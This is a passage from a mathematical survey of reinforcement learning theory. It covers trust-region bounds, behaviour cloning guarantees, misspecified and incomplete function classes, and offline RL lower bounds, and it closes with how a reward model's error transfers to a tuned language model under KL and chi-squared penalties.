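$$\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi'},d^\pi) \le \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi'},d^\pi)+\gamma\bar\alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi'},d^\pi)\le\frac{\gamma\bar\alpha}{1-\gamma},$$

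where $\bar\alpha$ is the distance between the action distributions of $\pi'$ and $\pi$, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits.

Let $\alpha$ be the largest such distance in any state and $A_{\max}$ the largest absolute advantage. Because $A^\pi(s,\pi)=0$, the additive inequality also gives $|A^\pi(s,\pi')|\le2\alpha A_{\max}$. Combining the bounds yields

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) \;\ge\; G(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

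Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces $\alpha^2$ with the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) gives the penalty in this form. The replacement is valid because the squared total variation distance is at most half the divergence.

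The predicted gain $G$ is first order in $\alpha$ and the penalty is second order, so a small enough step in a good direction is certain to help. However, the penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts an average per step into a return, and the other comes from the drift in visited states. The penalty is $360\,A_{\max}\alpha^2$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $39{,}600\,A_{\max}\alpha^2$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

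### When the penalty says nothing

The predicted gain can't exceed $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is at least this large once $\alpha\ge(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, so the bound can't certify any update this large as an improvement. The threshold is $\alpha=0.056$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.005$ for $\gamma=0.99$. Implementations typically limit the divergence to 0.01, which allows $\alpha$ to reach 0.07. At that limit, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the penalty in TRPO's form is 396, although no return exceeds 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

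Even an ideal step within the bound is tiny. Suppose the learner follows a better policy with probability $\alpha$ and the current one otherwise, as in the conservative policy iteration of Kakade and Langford. If the better policy's average advantage over $d^\pi$ is $g$, the same derivation gives a guaranteed gain of

$$\frac{\alpha g}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\gamma\alpha^2A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The guaranteed gain is largest at $\alpha=(1-\gamma)g/(4\gamma A_{\max})$, where it equals $g^2/(8\gamma A_{\max})$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $g=0.1$ and $A_{\max}=1$, this means following the better policy in only about one of every 4,000 decisions, for a guaranteed gain of 0.0013. Practical methods take much larger steps without this guarantee.

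The bound on the drift itself isn't far off in the worst case. Suppose $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ only by taking a wrong action 1% of the time, and after a wrong action it never returns to the states that $\pi$ visits. At $\gamma=0.99$, it spends 50% of its discounted time in new states, while the bound is 99%. In environments where a mistake has no lasting effect, the actual drift is much smaller, but the bound stays the same.

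PPO instead removes the incentive to move the ratio $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If all ratios were in that range, $\alpha$ would be at most 0.1, which at $\gamma=0.99$ still allows almost complete drift. The product of many ratios near one can also be large. Le and Ta study teams of agents that act independently and update one after another. Each agent's update reweights the shared advantage by the product of the earlier agents' ratios. They construct a voting game in which the second moment of this product is at least $1.5^k/2$ after $k$ updates, or about 1,660 after 20. When they trained 17 agents to control a simulated humanoid, the variance of the advantage estimates reached about a million. They address this by clipping the product itself.

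### Keeping a pretrained policy in place

A similar bound motivates a recent method for improving a policy after offline training. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) start with a policy and a Q function trained on a fixed dataset, then continue training on new experience only. Without the old data, performance often collapses early in this stage. To test whether changes in the Q function cause the collapse, they penalized the Q function's distance from its pretrained version. This slowed the changes, but performance still collapsed.

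Their method penalizes the policy's divergence from the pretrained policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ instead, with a weight that falls linearly to zero. Let $e(s,a)$ be the absolute error of the Q function. If true and estimated values are at most $Q_{\max}$ in size, $e$ lies between 0 and $2Q_{\max}$, and the additive inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e] \le \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}}[e]+2Q_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}).$$

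Cho and colleagues state this lemma with a constant twice as large. If the average divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ is at most $\delta$, their added term is of order $\sqrt\delta$, with a constant that grows with the horizon. By the drift argument above, the distance between the occupancies is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is below 1 only if $\delta<0.0002$. The lemma also doesn't show that the Q function is accurate on the occupancy of $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$.

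A second lemma bounds the total regret by the shortfall of the pretrained policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, counted once for each step with the penalty, plus terms of order $\sqrt\delta$ and the regret of ordinary training afterward. A long penalty phase therefore makes sense only if the pretrained policy is good. Over six simulated robot tasks, ANCHOR had the best average final success rate and substantially reduced the early collapse. These experiments support keeping the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$. Cho and colleagues present the lemmas as an interpretation of why this helps and do not claim that training converges.

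### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to predict the actions of an expert $\pi_E$ from recorded states. The sampling distribution is the expert's occupancy. A small mistake can take the learner to states that the expert never visits, where the density ratio is infinite and the training data contain no examples of what to do.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the resulting loss without a ratio. Suppose the expert is deterministic, episodes have $H$ steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in a state that the expert visits at step $h$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_h$ over the steps.

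Run both policies with the same random events. They visit the same states until the learner's first disagreement. Up to that point the learner is in the expert's states, so the first disagreement comes at step $h$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_h$. The learner can then lose at most the remaining $H-h+1$ rewards. Adding up gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{h=1}^H\varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1) \le H\sum_{h=1}^H\varepsilon_h = \varepsilon H^2.$$

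Ross and Bagnell write $T$ for the horizon, so researchers usually call this the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 100, which is as large as the whole return.

A small example attains the bound. In the first state, the expert's action leads to a region with reward 1 at every step, and any other action leads to a region with no reward and no exit. The learner takes a wrong action in the first state with probability $\varepsilon H$ and copies the expert everywhere else. Its average error on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$, and its expected loss is $\varepsilon H\times H=\varepsilon H^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$, the learner always takes a wrong action in the first state, even though its average accuracy on the expert's states is 99%.

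If the mistakes are instead spread evenly and independently over the steps, a learner that never recovers loses about 37 of the 100. The loss is much smaller if recovery is possible. By the performance-difference lemma, if the expert could take over after any mistake with at most 2 in additional loss, the total loss is at most twice the expected number of mistakes. This bound depends on mistakes in the states the learner itself visits, so DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, runs the learner and asks the expert to label the states it reaches. If the learner's error rate on those states is 1%, its loss over 100 steps is at most 2.

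### Log loss and the Hellinger distance

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask what $n$ complete expert trajectories guarantee. Their learner uses the log loss, which means that it picks the policy in a class $\Pi$ that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The analysis compares the distributions of whole trajectories, $P_\pi$ and $P_E$, using the squared Hellinger distance

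$$D_H^2(P_\pi,P_E) = \sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_E(\tau)}\Big)^2 = 2-2\sum_\tau\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)P_E(\tau)}.$$

It never exceeds 2, even when the density ratio is infinite.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the square root of the trajectory ratio $P_\pi(\tau)/P_E(\tau)$ has mean $1-D_H^2/2$ on the expert's data. The product of these square roots over $n$ independent trajectories therefore has a mean of at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy in $\Pi$ has a product larger than $\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. If $\Pi$ contains the expert, the policy that the log loss selects fits the data at least as well as the expert does, so its product is at least 1. Hence

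$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_E) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The transition probabilities cancel in the trajectory ratio, as they do in importance sampling. But the argument needs only the mean of the ratio's square root, so it doesn't depend on the ratio's second moment, which causes the curse of horizon.

Now suppose the expert is deterministic. Trajectories on which the learner deviates at some step have probability zero under $P_E$, so each contributes its full probability $P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)$ to the squared Hellinger distance. The chance that the learner ever deviates is therefore at most $D_H^2$. If no trajectory has a total reward above $R$,

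$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi) \le R\,D_H^2 \le \frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million policies, $\delta=0.01$ and 1,000 trajectories, the chance of deviating is at most 3.7%. The loss is then at most 3.7 out of 100 when each of 100 steps has a reward of at most 1, and at most 0.037 when the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1. The bound on the loss grows linearly with the horizon in the first case and doesn't depend on it in the second.

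This is consistent with the lower-bound example. If $p$ is the chance of at least one disagreement on an expert trajectory, the average error $\varepsilon$ per step can be anywhere from $p/H$ to $p$. Ross and Bagnell's bound is stated in terms of $\varepsilon$, so it has to cover the worst case, $p=\varepsilon H$, while the new analysis bounds $p$ directly. For a class of deterministic policies, any policy that matches all the recorded actions has a similar guarantee, since a policy that disagrees with the expert on a fraction $p$ of trajectories matches all the actions in $n$ of them with probability at most $e^{-pn}$. The log loss extends the result to stochastic policies.

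The improvement depends on several conditions:

- The size of $\Pi$ must not grow quickly with the horizon. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$, and the loss with a reward at every step is again quadratic in $H$.
- The $1/n$ rate requires a deterministic expert. If the expert randomizes, a total variation argument gives a loss of at most $R\,D_H$, which is 19 in the example with 100 steps. Foster and colleagues replace $R$ in the leading term with the standard deviation of the return that comes from the expert's own random choices, but the rate is still $1/\sqrt n$.
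- The class must contain the expert. Log loss is infinite for a policy that gives probability zero to even one recorded action, so a class that can't represent a rare habit of the expert may have to distort its other predictions to allow for it.

Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner visits can't improve the worst-case guarantee for deterministic experts. DAgger's advantage therefore requires additional structure, such as mistakes that the expert can recover from with little loss of reward.

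## Wrong and insufficient function classes

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the function class contains the function being learned and, often, the one-step update of each of its members. If the first assumption fails, the error on the data no longer goes to zero, and the density ratio can multiply the remaining error. If only the second fails, the true value function is still in the class, but a learner may be unable to find it even when the largest density ratio is close to one.

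### Least squares with a slightly wrong class

Suppose no function in $\mathcal{F}$ equals the regression target $f^*$, but one member, $\bar f$, is within $\varepsilon$ of it at every input. This $\varepsilon$ is the misspecification in the worst-case norm. Under any distribution $\nu$, the mean squared error of $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so one might expect least squares to do about as well given enough data.

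The standard argument gives a weaker guarantee. With unlimited data, least squares finds a function whose mean squared error under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$. If $C$ is the largest ratio of $\nu$ to $\mu$, the largest-ratio inequality then bounds the error under $\nu$ only by $C\varepsilon^2$. Amortila and colleagues call this extra factor misspecification amplification and show that it occurs even with a class of two functions.

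Let $\mu$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$ and $\nu$ uniform on $[0, 0.05]$, so that $C=20$. The target is ½ everywhere. One function exceeds the target by 0.1 everywhere, and another exceeds it by 0.447 on $[0, 0.05]$ and equals it elsewhere.

| | Error on the test interval | Error elsewhere | Mean squared error under $\mu$ | Mean squared error under $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out error | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
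| Concentrated error | 0.447 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The two functions have the same error on the training distribution. If we lower the concentrated error from 0.447 to 0.44, the second function has the lower training error, 0.0097, but its test error is 0.194. More data only makes least squares more likely to choose the second function.

Some obvious remedies don't solve the problem. Certain aggregation methods mix functions instead of picking one, but in this example the mixture with the lowest training error weights both functions equally and still has a test error of 0.075. Minimizing the largest deviation from the outputs, instead of the average squared deviation, can fail when the outputs are noisy. If an output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of ¼ is sometimes off by ¾, while the wrong prediction of ½ is always off by ½.

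It also matters that some function in the class is close to the target everywhere. If we knew only that some function in the class had small average error under $\mu$, the class might consist of the second function alone, and no method that picks from the class could avoid the amplification.

### Disagreement-based regression

Least squares prefers the second function because it is slightly better on 95% of the inputs, which outweighs being much worse on the other 5%. Amortila and colleagues propose a method, disagreement-based regression, that ignores small differences of this kind. For two functions $f$ and $g$, let $W_{f,g}(x)$ be 1 where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$ and 0 elsewhere. The method picks

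$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_{f,g}(x_i)\Big\{(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big\}.$$

The method compares each candidate $f$ with every other candidate $g$, using only the inputs where their predictions differ by at least $\tau$. For each $f$, it finds the largest amount by which the loss of $f$ exceeds the loss of any $g$, and it picks the $f$ for which this amount is smallest. In the example, let $\tau=3\varepsilon=0.3$ and let the concentrated error be 0.44. The two functions' predictions differ by 0.34 on the test interval and by 0.1 elsewhere, so the method compares their losses only on the test interval. The function with the spread-out error has the lower loss there, so the method picks it once there are enough data.

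The general proof has three steps, with $\tau=3\varepsilon$ throughout:

1. Where a rival differs from $\bar f$ by at least $3\varepsilon$, its error is at least $2\varepsilon$, and the error of $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon$. So with unlimited data no rival beats $\bar f$.
2. The chosen function $\hat f$ does at least as well against its strongest rival as $\bar f$ does. It therefore can't lose to $\bar f$ by more than sampling error, which is of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$. By the first step, $\hat f$ has the larger squared error at every input that counts. The differences all have the same sign, so they can't cancel.
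3. Where $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ differ by less than $3\varepsilon$, the error of $\hat f$ is below $4\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution. The density ratio multiplies only the excess error on the remaining inputs, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big] \;\le\; 17\,\varepsilon^2+O\Big(\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}\Big).$$

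The misspecification term no longer contains $C$. This hardly matters for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=20$, since $17\varepsilon^2$ is 0.17 and least squares has an error of about 0.2. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=1{,}000$, the term is 0.0017, while the least-squares error can be close to 0.1. The constant in the second term is also large. With a million functions, $\delta=0.01$ and $C=20$, reducing that term to 0.01 takes about 2 million records under the proof's constant.

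The method needs no information about $\nu$, and a variant works without knowing $\varepsilon$. But the filter $W_{f,g}$ jumps between 0 and 1 as the functions change, so the optimization problem is neither smooth nor convex. Amortila and colleagues don't expect it to be computationally tractable, and they leave open how common misspecification amplification is in practice.

### What a bounded density ratio buys

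The same filter works in reinforcement learning. Suppose some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of its own one-step update, and the update of every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of some member. The bound on the policy's loss for ordinary Bellman residual minimization then has a misspecification term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ is the concentrability coefficient. The filter reduces this term to order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $C=20$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the term falls from 4.5 to 1, ignoring constants. In the exploration algorithm GOLF, the filter limits the regret from misspecification to order $\varepsilon HT$, with no factor for coverability.

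These results require bounded density ratios. Coefficients such as $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$, which measure only how much the Bellman errors of a function class can grow, are often much smaller than these ratios, but amplification can be unavoidable when only such a coefficient is bounded.

A small regression problem shows why. The class contains the functions $\theta\phi$ of a single feature $\phi$. Every record has $\phi=0.1$, and the target policy visits only states with $\phi=1$, so the mean square of any function in the class is 100 times as large on the target states as on the records. Suppose the recorded outputs average zero and the misspecification $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The true value at the target states could then be 0.11, since $\theta=0.1$ would be within 0.01 of the truth everywhere, or $-0.11$, by the same argument with $\theta=-0.1$. The data are the same in both cases, so no method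 can guarantee an error below 0.11, which is roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{100}$.

If the density ratio is bounded, the target states must appear in the data, so the learner can check its predictions there. Amortila and colleagues combine their guarantee with earlier lower bounds for linear classes to separate the two ways of measuring coverage. A learner could also ignore the function class and estimate every state separately, which removes misspecification, but the number of records it needs then grows with the number of states.

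### How fitted Q evaluation diverges

Now suppose the class does contain $Q^\pi$ but isn't Bellman complete. Fitted Q evaluation can then diverge even without noise and with unlimited data.

An MDP has two states, A and B, and a single action that leads to B from either state. All rewards are zero, so the true value is zero in both states. The function class contains the functions with value $\theta$ at A and $2\theta$ at B, so it includes the true value function, at $\theta=0$. Half the data come from each state. If $\gamma=0.9$ and every trajectory starts at A, the occupancy is 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B, so the largest density ratio is only 1.8.

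The initial parameter $\theta=1$ gives values of 1 at A and 2 at B. The next state is always B, so the regression target is $0.9\times2=1.8$ at both states. No function in the class has equal nonzero values at A and B. The best fit is $\theta=1.08$, with values of 1.08 and 2.16. Each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error from 2 to 1.8, but the regression step then raises it to 2.16.

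If a fraction $p$ of the data comes from A, each round multiplies $\theta$ by $0.9\,(4-2p)/(4-3p)$. This factor exceeds 1 when $p$ is above ⅓, and at $p = ⅓$ the largest density ratio is 1.35. With data from the target policy's own occupancy, $p$ is 0.1, the factor is about 0.92 and the error shrinks to zero. Researchers have known examples of this kind since the 1990s. Fitted Q iteration can also oscillate, and Chen and Jiang prove that it does so whenever the Bellman residual minimization objective, with its second function taken from the same class, has a minimum above zero.

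In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021), Wang, Wu, Salakhutdinov and Kakade found substantial error growth even with features from neural networks already trained on the same task. Offline methods were stable only when the data distribution was very close to that of the target policy.

### Measuring how incomplete a class is

Bellman residual minimization doesn't iterate, so it can't diverge in this way. With unlimited data, it minimizes

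$$M(f) = \|f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{2,\mu}^2-\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\|g-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{2,\mu}^2.$$

The second term is zero for a complete class. Otherwise it hides part of the Bellman error from the learner. Zanette measures the largest fraction that it can hide:

$$\beta = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\;\frac{\|g-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{2,\mu}}{\|f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{2,\mu}},$$

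where the maximum leaves out functions with no Bellman error. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, because $g=f$ is always allowed. It follows that $M(f)\ge(1-\beta^2)\,\|f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{2,\mu}^2$, so if $\beta<1$, a function with $M(f)$ near zero also has a Bellman error near zero on the data.

Older analyses add a term for incompleteness that does not shrink with more data. This term is $\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$ times the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from any update $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ to the class. Zanette replaces it with a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ on the statistical error. At $\beta=0.7$ the bound is about three times as large as for a complete class, but it still goes to zero as the data grow. When $\beta$ is close to 1, the older bound can be smaller for a given dataset.

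In the two-state example with equal data from A and B, the mean squared Bellman error is $0.34\,\theta^2$, and the hidden part is $0.324\,\theta^2$. So $\beta$ is about 0.976 and the factor is 42. The minimizer is still $\theta=0$, but the guarantee needs about 1,760 times as many records as for a complete class. (The bound also covers the result of fitted Q evaluation if that method converges, which it doesn't here.)

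When exactly a third of the data come from A, every $\theta$ reproduces itself in the regression, $\beta$ is 1, and $M$ is zero for the whole class. Minimizing $M$ therefore can't distinguish the correct function from the others. But the transitions aren't random, so the ordinary training loss is an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error, and minimizing it does recover the correct function, $\theta=0$. This example therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that always succeeds under realizability and concentrability.

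### The conjecture that realizability is not enough

In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that no such algorithm exists among learners that see a state only through the values that the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ assign to it. They conjectured that, when $\mathcal{F}$ is merely realizable, such a learner can't always find a good policy from a number of records polynomial in the effective horizon, $C$, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the allowed shortfall.

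They couldn't prove it, but they showed that two natural kinds of counterexample fail. A small table of states that the data cover evenly doesn't work, because the learner can merge all states with identical values and solve the smaller problem. A small family of possible environments doesn't work either, because a learner that knows the family can get completeness by adding a small second class that contains all the one-step updates, as in the earlier tree example. A counterexample must therefore have many states and a huge number of possible environments that share only a few value functions.

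Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by constructing a family of hard problems. For any $S\ge9$ and any $\gamma$ between ½ and 1, the construction gives problems with at most $S$ states and two actions, a class of two functions and a sampling distribution with $C\le16$. The class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy, not just the best one. Yet any algorithm with fewer than $c\,S^{1/3}$ records has an expected shortfall of at least $c'/(1-\gamma)$ on some problem in the family, where $c$ and $c'$ are fixed constants.

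### Hiding the answer among unreachable states

The learner in this construction makes only one decision, in the first state. A safe action leads to a known, constant reward. A risky action leads to a random state in a hidden subset of the many intermediate states. No policy can reach the others. From an intermediate state, the process moves to a final state X, Y or Z and stays there, whatever the learner does. The reward per step is 1 at X and 0 at Y, and the reward at Z depends on the type of environment.

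| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | ½ | ¼ |
| From a reachable state | X with probability ¼, otherwise Y | X with probability ½, otherwise Y |
| From an unreachable state | Z with probability ¾, otherwise Y | Z with probability ½, otherwise Y |
| Reward per step at Z | ⅓ | 1 |
| Expected reward per step after any intermediate state | ¼ | ½ |
| Share of X, Y and Z after a random intermediate state | ⅛, ½, ⅜ | ⅛, ½, ⅜ |

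At $\gamma=0.9$ the safe action is worth about 3.04. The risky action is worth 2.03 in type 1 and 4.05 in type 2, so the learner has to find out which type it faces.

Half the records start from an intermediate state chosen uniformly at random. The others start from one of four states: the first state, X, Y, or the state that the safe action leads to. No record includes the reward at Z. This omission doesn't increase the concentrability coefficient, because no policy reaches Z.

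The last row of the table shows why the records are useless when the same intermediate state hardly ever appears twice. A record of the risky action shows that one intermediate state is reachable, but the dataset almost certainly contains no record of what happens from that state. Records from intermediate states end in X, Y or Z with the same probabilities in both types. Telling the types apart requires states that appear more than once, and when there are enough intermediate states, the dataset contains almost none.

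The proof shows that if $n\le(S-5)^{1/3}/20$, the expected shortfall is at least $\gamma^2/(32(1-\gamma))$ on some problem in the family. This lower bound is about 0.25 at $\gamma=0.9$. Guaranteeing it for every learner with 100,000 records takes about $8\times10^{18}$ states, which is fewer than the number of possible eight-pixel images with 256 shades of gray.

The difficulty arises because the data include intermediate states that can't be reached. If all of them were reachable, the share of records that lead to X would be ¼ or ½, and a few dozen records would settle the question. A learner that could act would need to try the risky action only a few times. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. The concentrability coefficient doesn't reflect it, because it is large only when the data contain too little of what some policy visits.

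The example violates the stronger conditions under which learning is possible. Completeness fails because applying the type 2 update to the type 1 value function gives different values at reachable and unreachable states. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible hidden subset, so the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to $S$. The example also violates Munos's 2003 condition that no transition probability exceeds a constant times $\mu$, because unreachable states often lead to Z and $\mu$ gives Z no probability. Under that condition, an algorithm that Xie and Jiang published in 2021 needs only realizability.

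### Does data from real trajectories help?

No policy could have produced the unreachable states in these records, so one might hope that data from a policy would be enough. Foster and colleagues address this with a second construction. It stacks several layers of intermediate states, and the states that lead to Z in the first construction lead to the next layer instead. Policies can now reach Z, but only with a probability that falls exponentially in the number of layers, so the data can almost leave it out. Up to a constant, the number of records needed is at least

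$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}.$$

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that these data come only from the first two steps of an episode and omit the later steps. They prove a lower bound for complete trajectories from a single logging policy, where the task is to estimate the return of one target policy whose Q function is in the class. The number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with $H$, even with two actions and a concentrability coefficient polynomial in $H$.

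Jia and colleagues also identify a better measure of coverage. If every function in the class gives two states the same values, and each state appears at most once in the data, the learner can do little better than treat them as one state. They therefore merge such states, average their transitions over the data and compute the density ratio in the merged problem. They show that this aggregated concentrability coefficient gives upper and lower bounds on the data needed for policy evaluation in the worst case. In the first construction by Foster and colleagues, the intermediate states all merge into one. The merged state leads to Z with probability ⅜, but no record starts from Z, so the aggregated coefficient is infinite even though the ordinary one is at most 16.

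Trajectories do help under a stronger assumption about the function class. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that the Q function of every policy is linear in $D$ known features and that the data cover all policies. They prove that a learner can then find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one from a number of trajectories of order

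$$\frac{C^4H^7D^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, however many states there are.

Their method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. Its regression target is the sum of the recorded rewards until the trajectory reaches a state where the choice does matter, plus the value there. If the right states are skipped, this target is always linear in the features, so the problem behaves as if the class were complete. The method needs trajectories because separate transitions don't show where the same trajectory goes next. In the first construction by Foster and colleagues, actions have no effect in the intermediate states, so the method would skip those states and link the risky action directly to X or Y.

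The guarantee is far from practical. For $C=2$, $H=10$, $D=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula requires 100 billion trajectories if the hidden constant is one. Tkachuk and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists. Che suggests a related but practical method, the $\lambda$-return, which takes a weighted average of regression targets computed over different numbers of steps. Ideally the weights would depend on the state, but nobody yet knows how to choose them.

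### Which combinations are enough

Covering features is a weaker requirement than covering states, and it fails even more severely. Che cites a lower bound of order $(D/2)^H$ records even when every policy's Q function is linear and the data vary in all feature directions. For $D=10$ and $H=20$, this is about 95 trillion records. Errors in the regression targets can grow by a factor of order $\sqrt D$ at each step back from the end of the episode.

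The table lists the main combinations. "Yes" means that a number of records polynomial in the relevant quantities is enough, regardless of the number of states.

| The class contains | The data cover | Form of the data | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's Q function, linear | All feature directions | Single transitions | No |
| Every policy's Q function | All policies | Single transitions | No |
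| The target policy's Q function | The target policy | Trajectories | No, for evaluation |
| Every policy's Q function, linear | All policies | Trajectories | Yes |
| The best policy's Q function | Every possible next state | Single transitions | Yes |
| The best policy's Q function and all one-step updates | All policies | Single transitions | Yes |

A learner can also succeed without completeness if it has a suitable class of density ratios or a small class of environment models that contains the true one. The table omits one natural case, in which the trajectories cover only one good policy and the function class contains every policy's Q function. In 2025, Che knew of no result for this case but suspected that the multi-step targets of Tkachuk and colleagues would make it solvable.

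## Fine-tuning language models: KL and chi-squared divergence

Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a reference model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then tunes the reference model to give answers with higher predicted rewards. The reward model may have a small average error on the reference model's answers, but the tuned model gives different answers.

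### The bound for prompts and answers

Let the state $s$ be the prompt and the action $a$ the complete answer. The model makes one decision per prompt, so $\gamma$ and $H$ drop out and the return $J(\pi)$ is the average reward. Prompts have the same distribution $\rho$ in training and in use, so $\rho$ cancels in the density ratio:

$$\mu(s,a)=\rho(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s),\qquad d^\pi(s,a)=\rho(s)\,\pi(a\mid s),\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

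A developer can compute this ratio for any given answer, because both models assign the answer a known probability. Let $g=\hat r-r$ be the error of the reward model, $\varepsilon$ its root mean square under $\mu$, and $\chi^2_\pi$ the chi-squared divergence of $d^\pi$ from $\mu$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|g|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2_\pi}.$$

Comparisons need a small change. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(s,a)-r(s,b))})$. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt changes no preference, so the data determine only differences. Let $\varepsilon_\Delta$ be the root mean squared error of the predicted difference between two independent reference answers. For each prompt, the mean square of this error is twice the variance of $g$. The version of the chi-squared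 bound that subtracts averages therefore gives

$$\Big|\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon_\Delta\sqrt{\chi^2_\pi/2},$$

where $\hat J$ is the average predicted reward. This bounds the error in the predicted improvement over the reference model, which is all that a developer needs to compare policies.

### A rare answer with a large error

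RLHF usually includes a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to keep the tuned model close to the reference model. The penalty limits the average of $\log w$ under the tuned model, but the transfer bound depends on the average of $w^2$ under the reference model. The average of $w^2$ can be very large even when the KL divergence is moderate.

Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0. The reward model predicts this correctly except on a set of answers with a total reference probability of one in a million, where it predicts 1. With $\beta\approx0.072$, the policy that maximizes predicted reward minus the penalty gives this set a probability of 0.5.

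| | Value |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | 6.2 nats |
| Largest density ratio | 500,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 250,000 |
| Mean squared error on reference answers | 0.000001 |
| Average error on the tuned model's answers | 0.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz bound on that error | 0.5000003 |

The bound is almost exact because the error is almost proportional to the density ratio.

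The KL divergence does impose some limit. If answers with reference probability $p$ get probability $q$ under the tuned model, then

$$q\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

In the example this limit is also 0.5, but it shrinks only logarithmically as the answers get rarer. At 6.2 nats, guaranteeing that $q$ is at most 0.05 requires a reference probability of $10^{-60}$.

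Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a lemma that compares the two constraints. For a fixed limit on the divergence, an answer of reference probability $\delta$ can reach a probability of order $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under a KL limit, but only of order $\sqrt\delta$ under a chi-squared limit. With both limits set to 1, the largest possible probabilities are:

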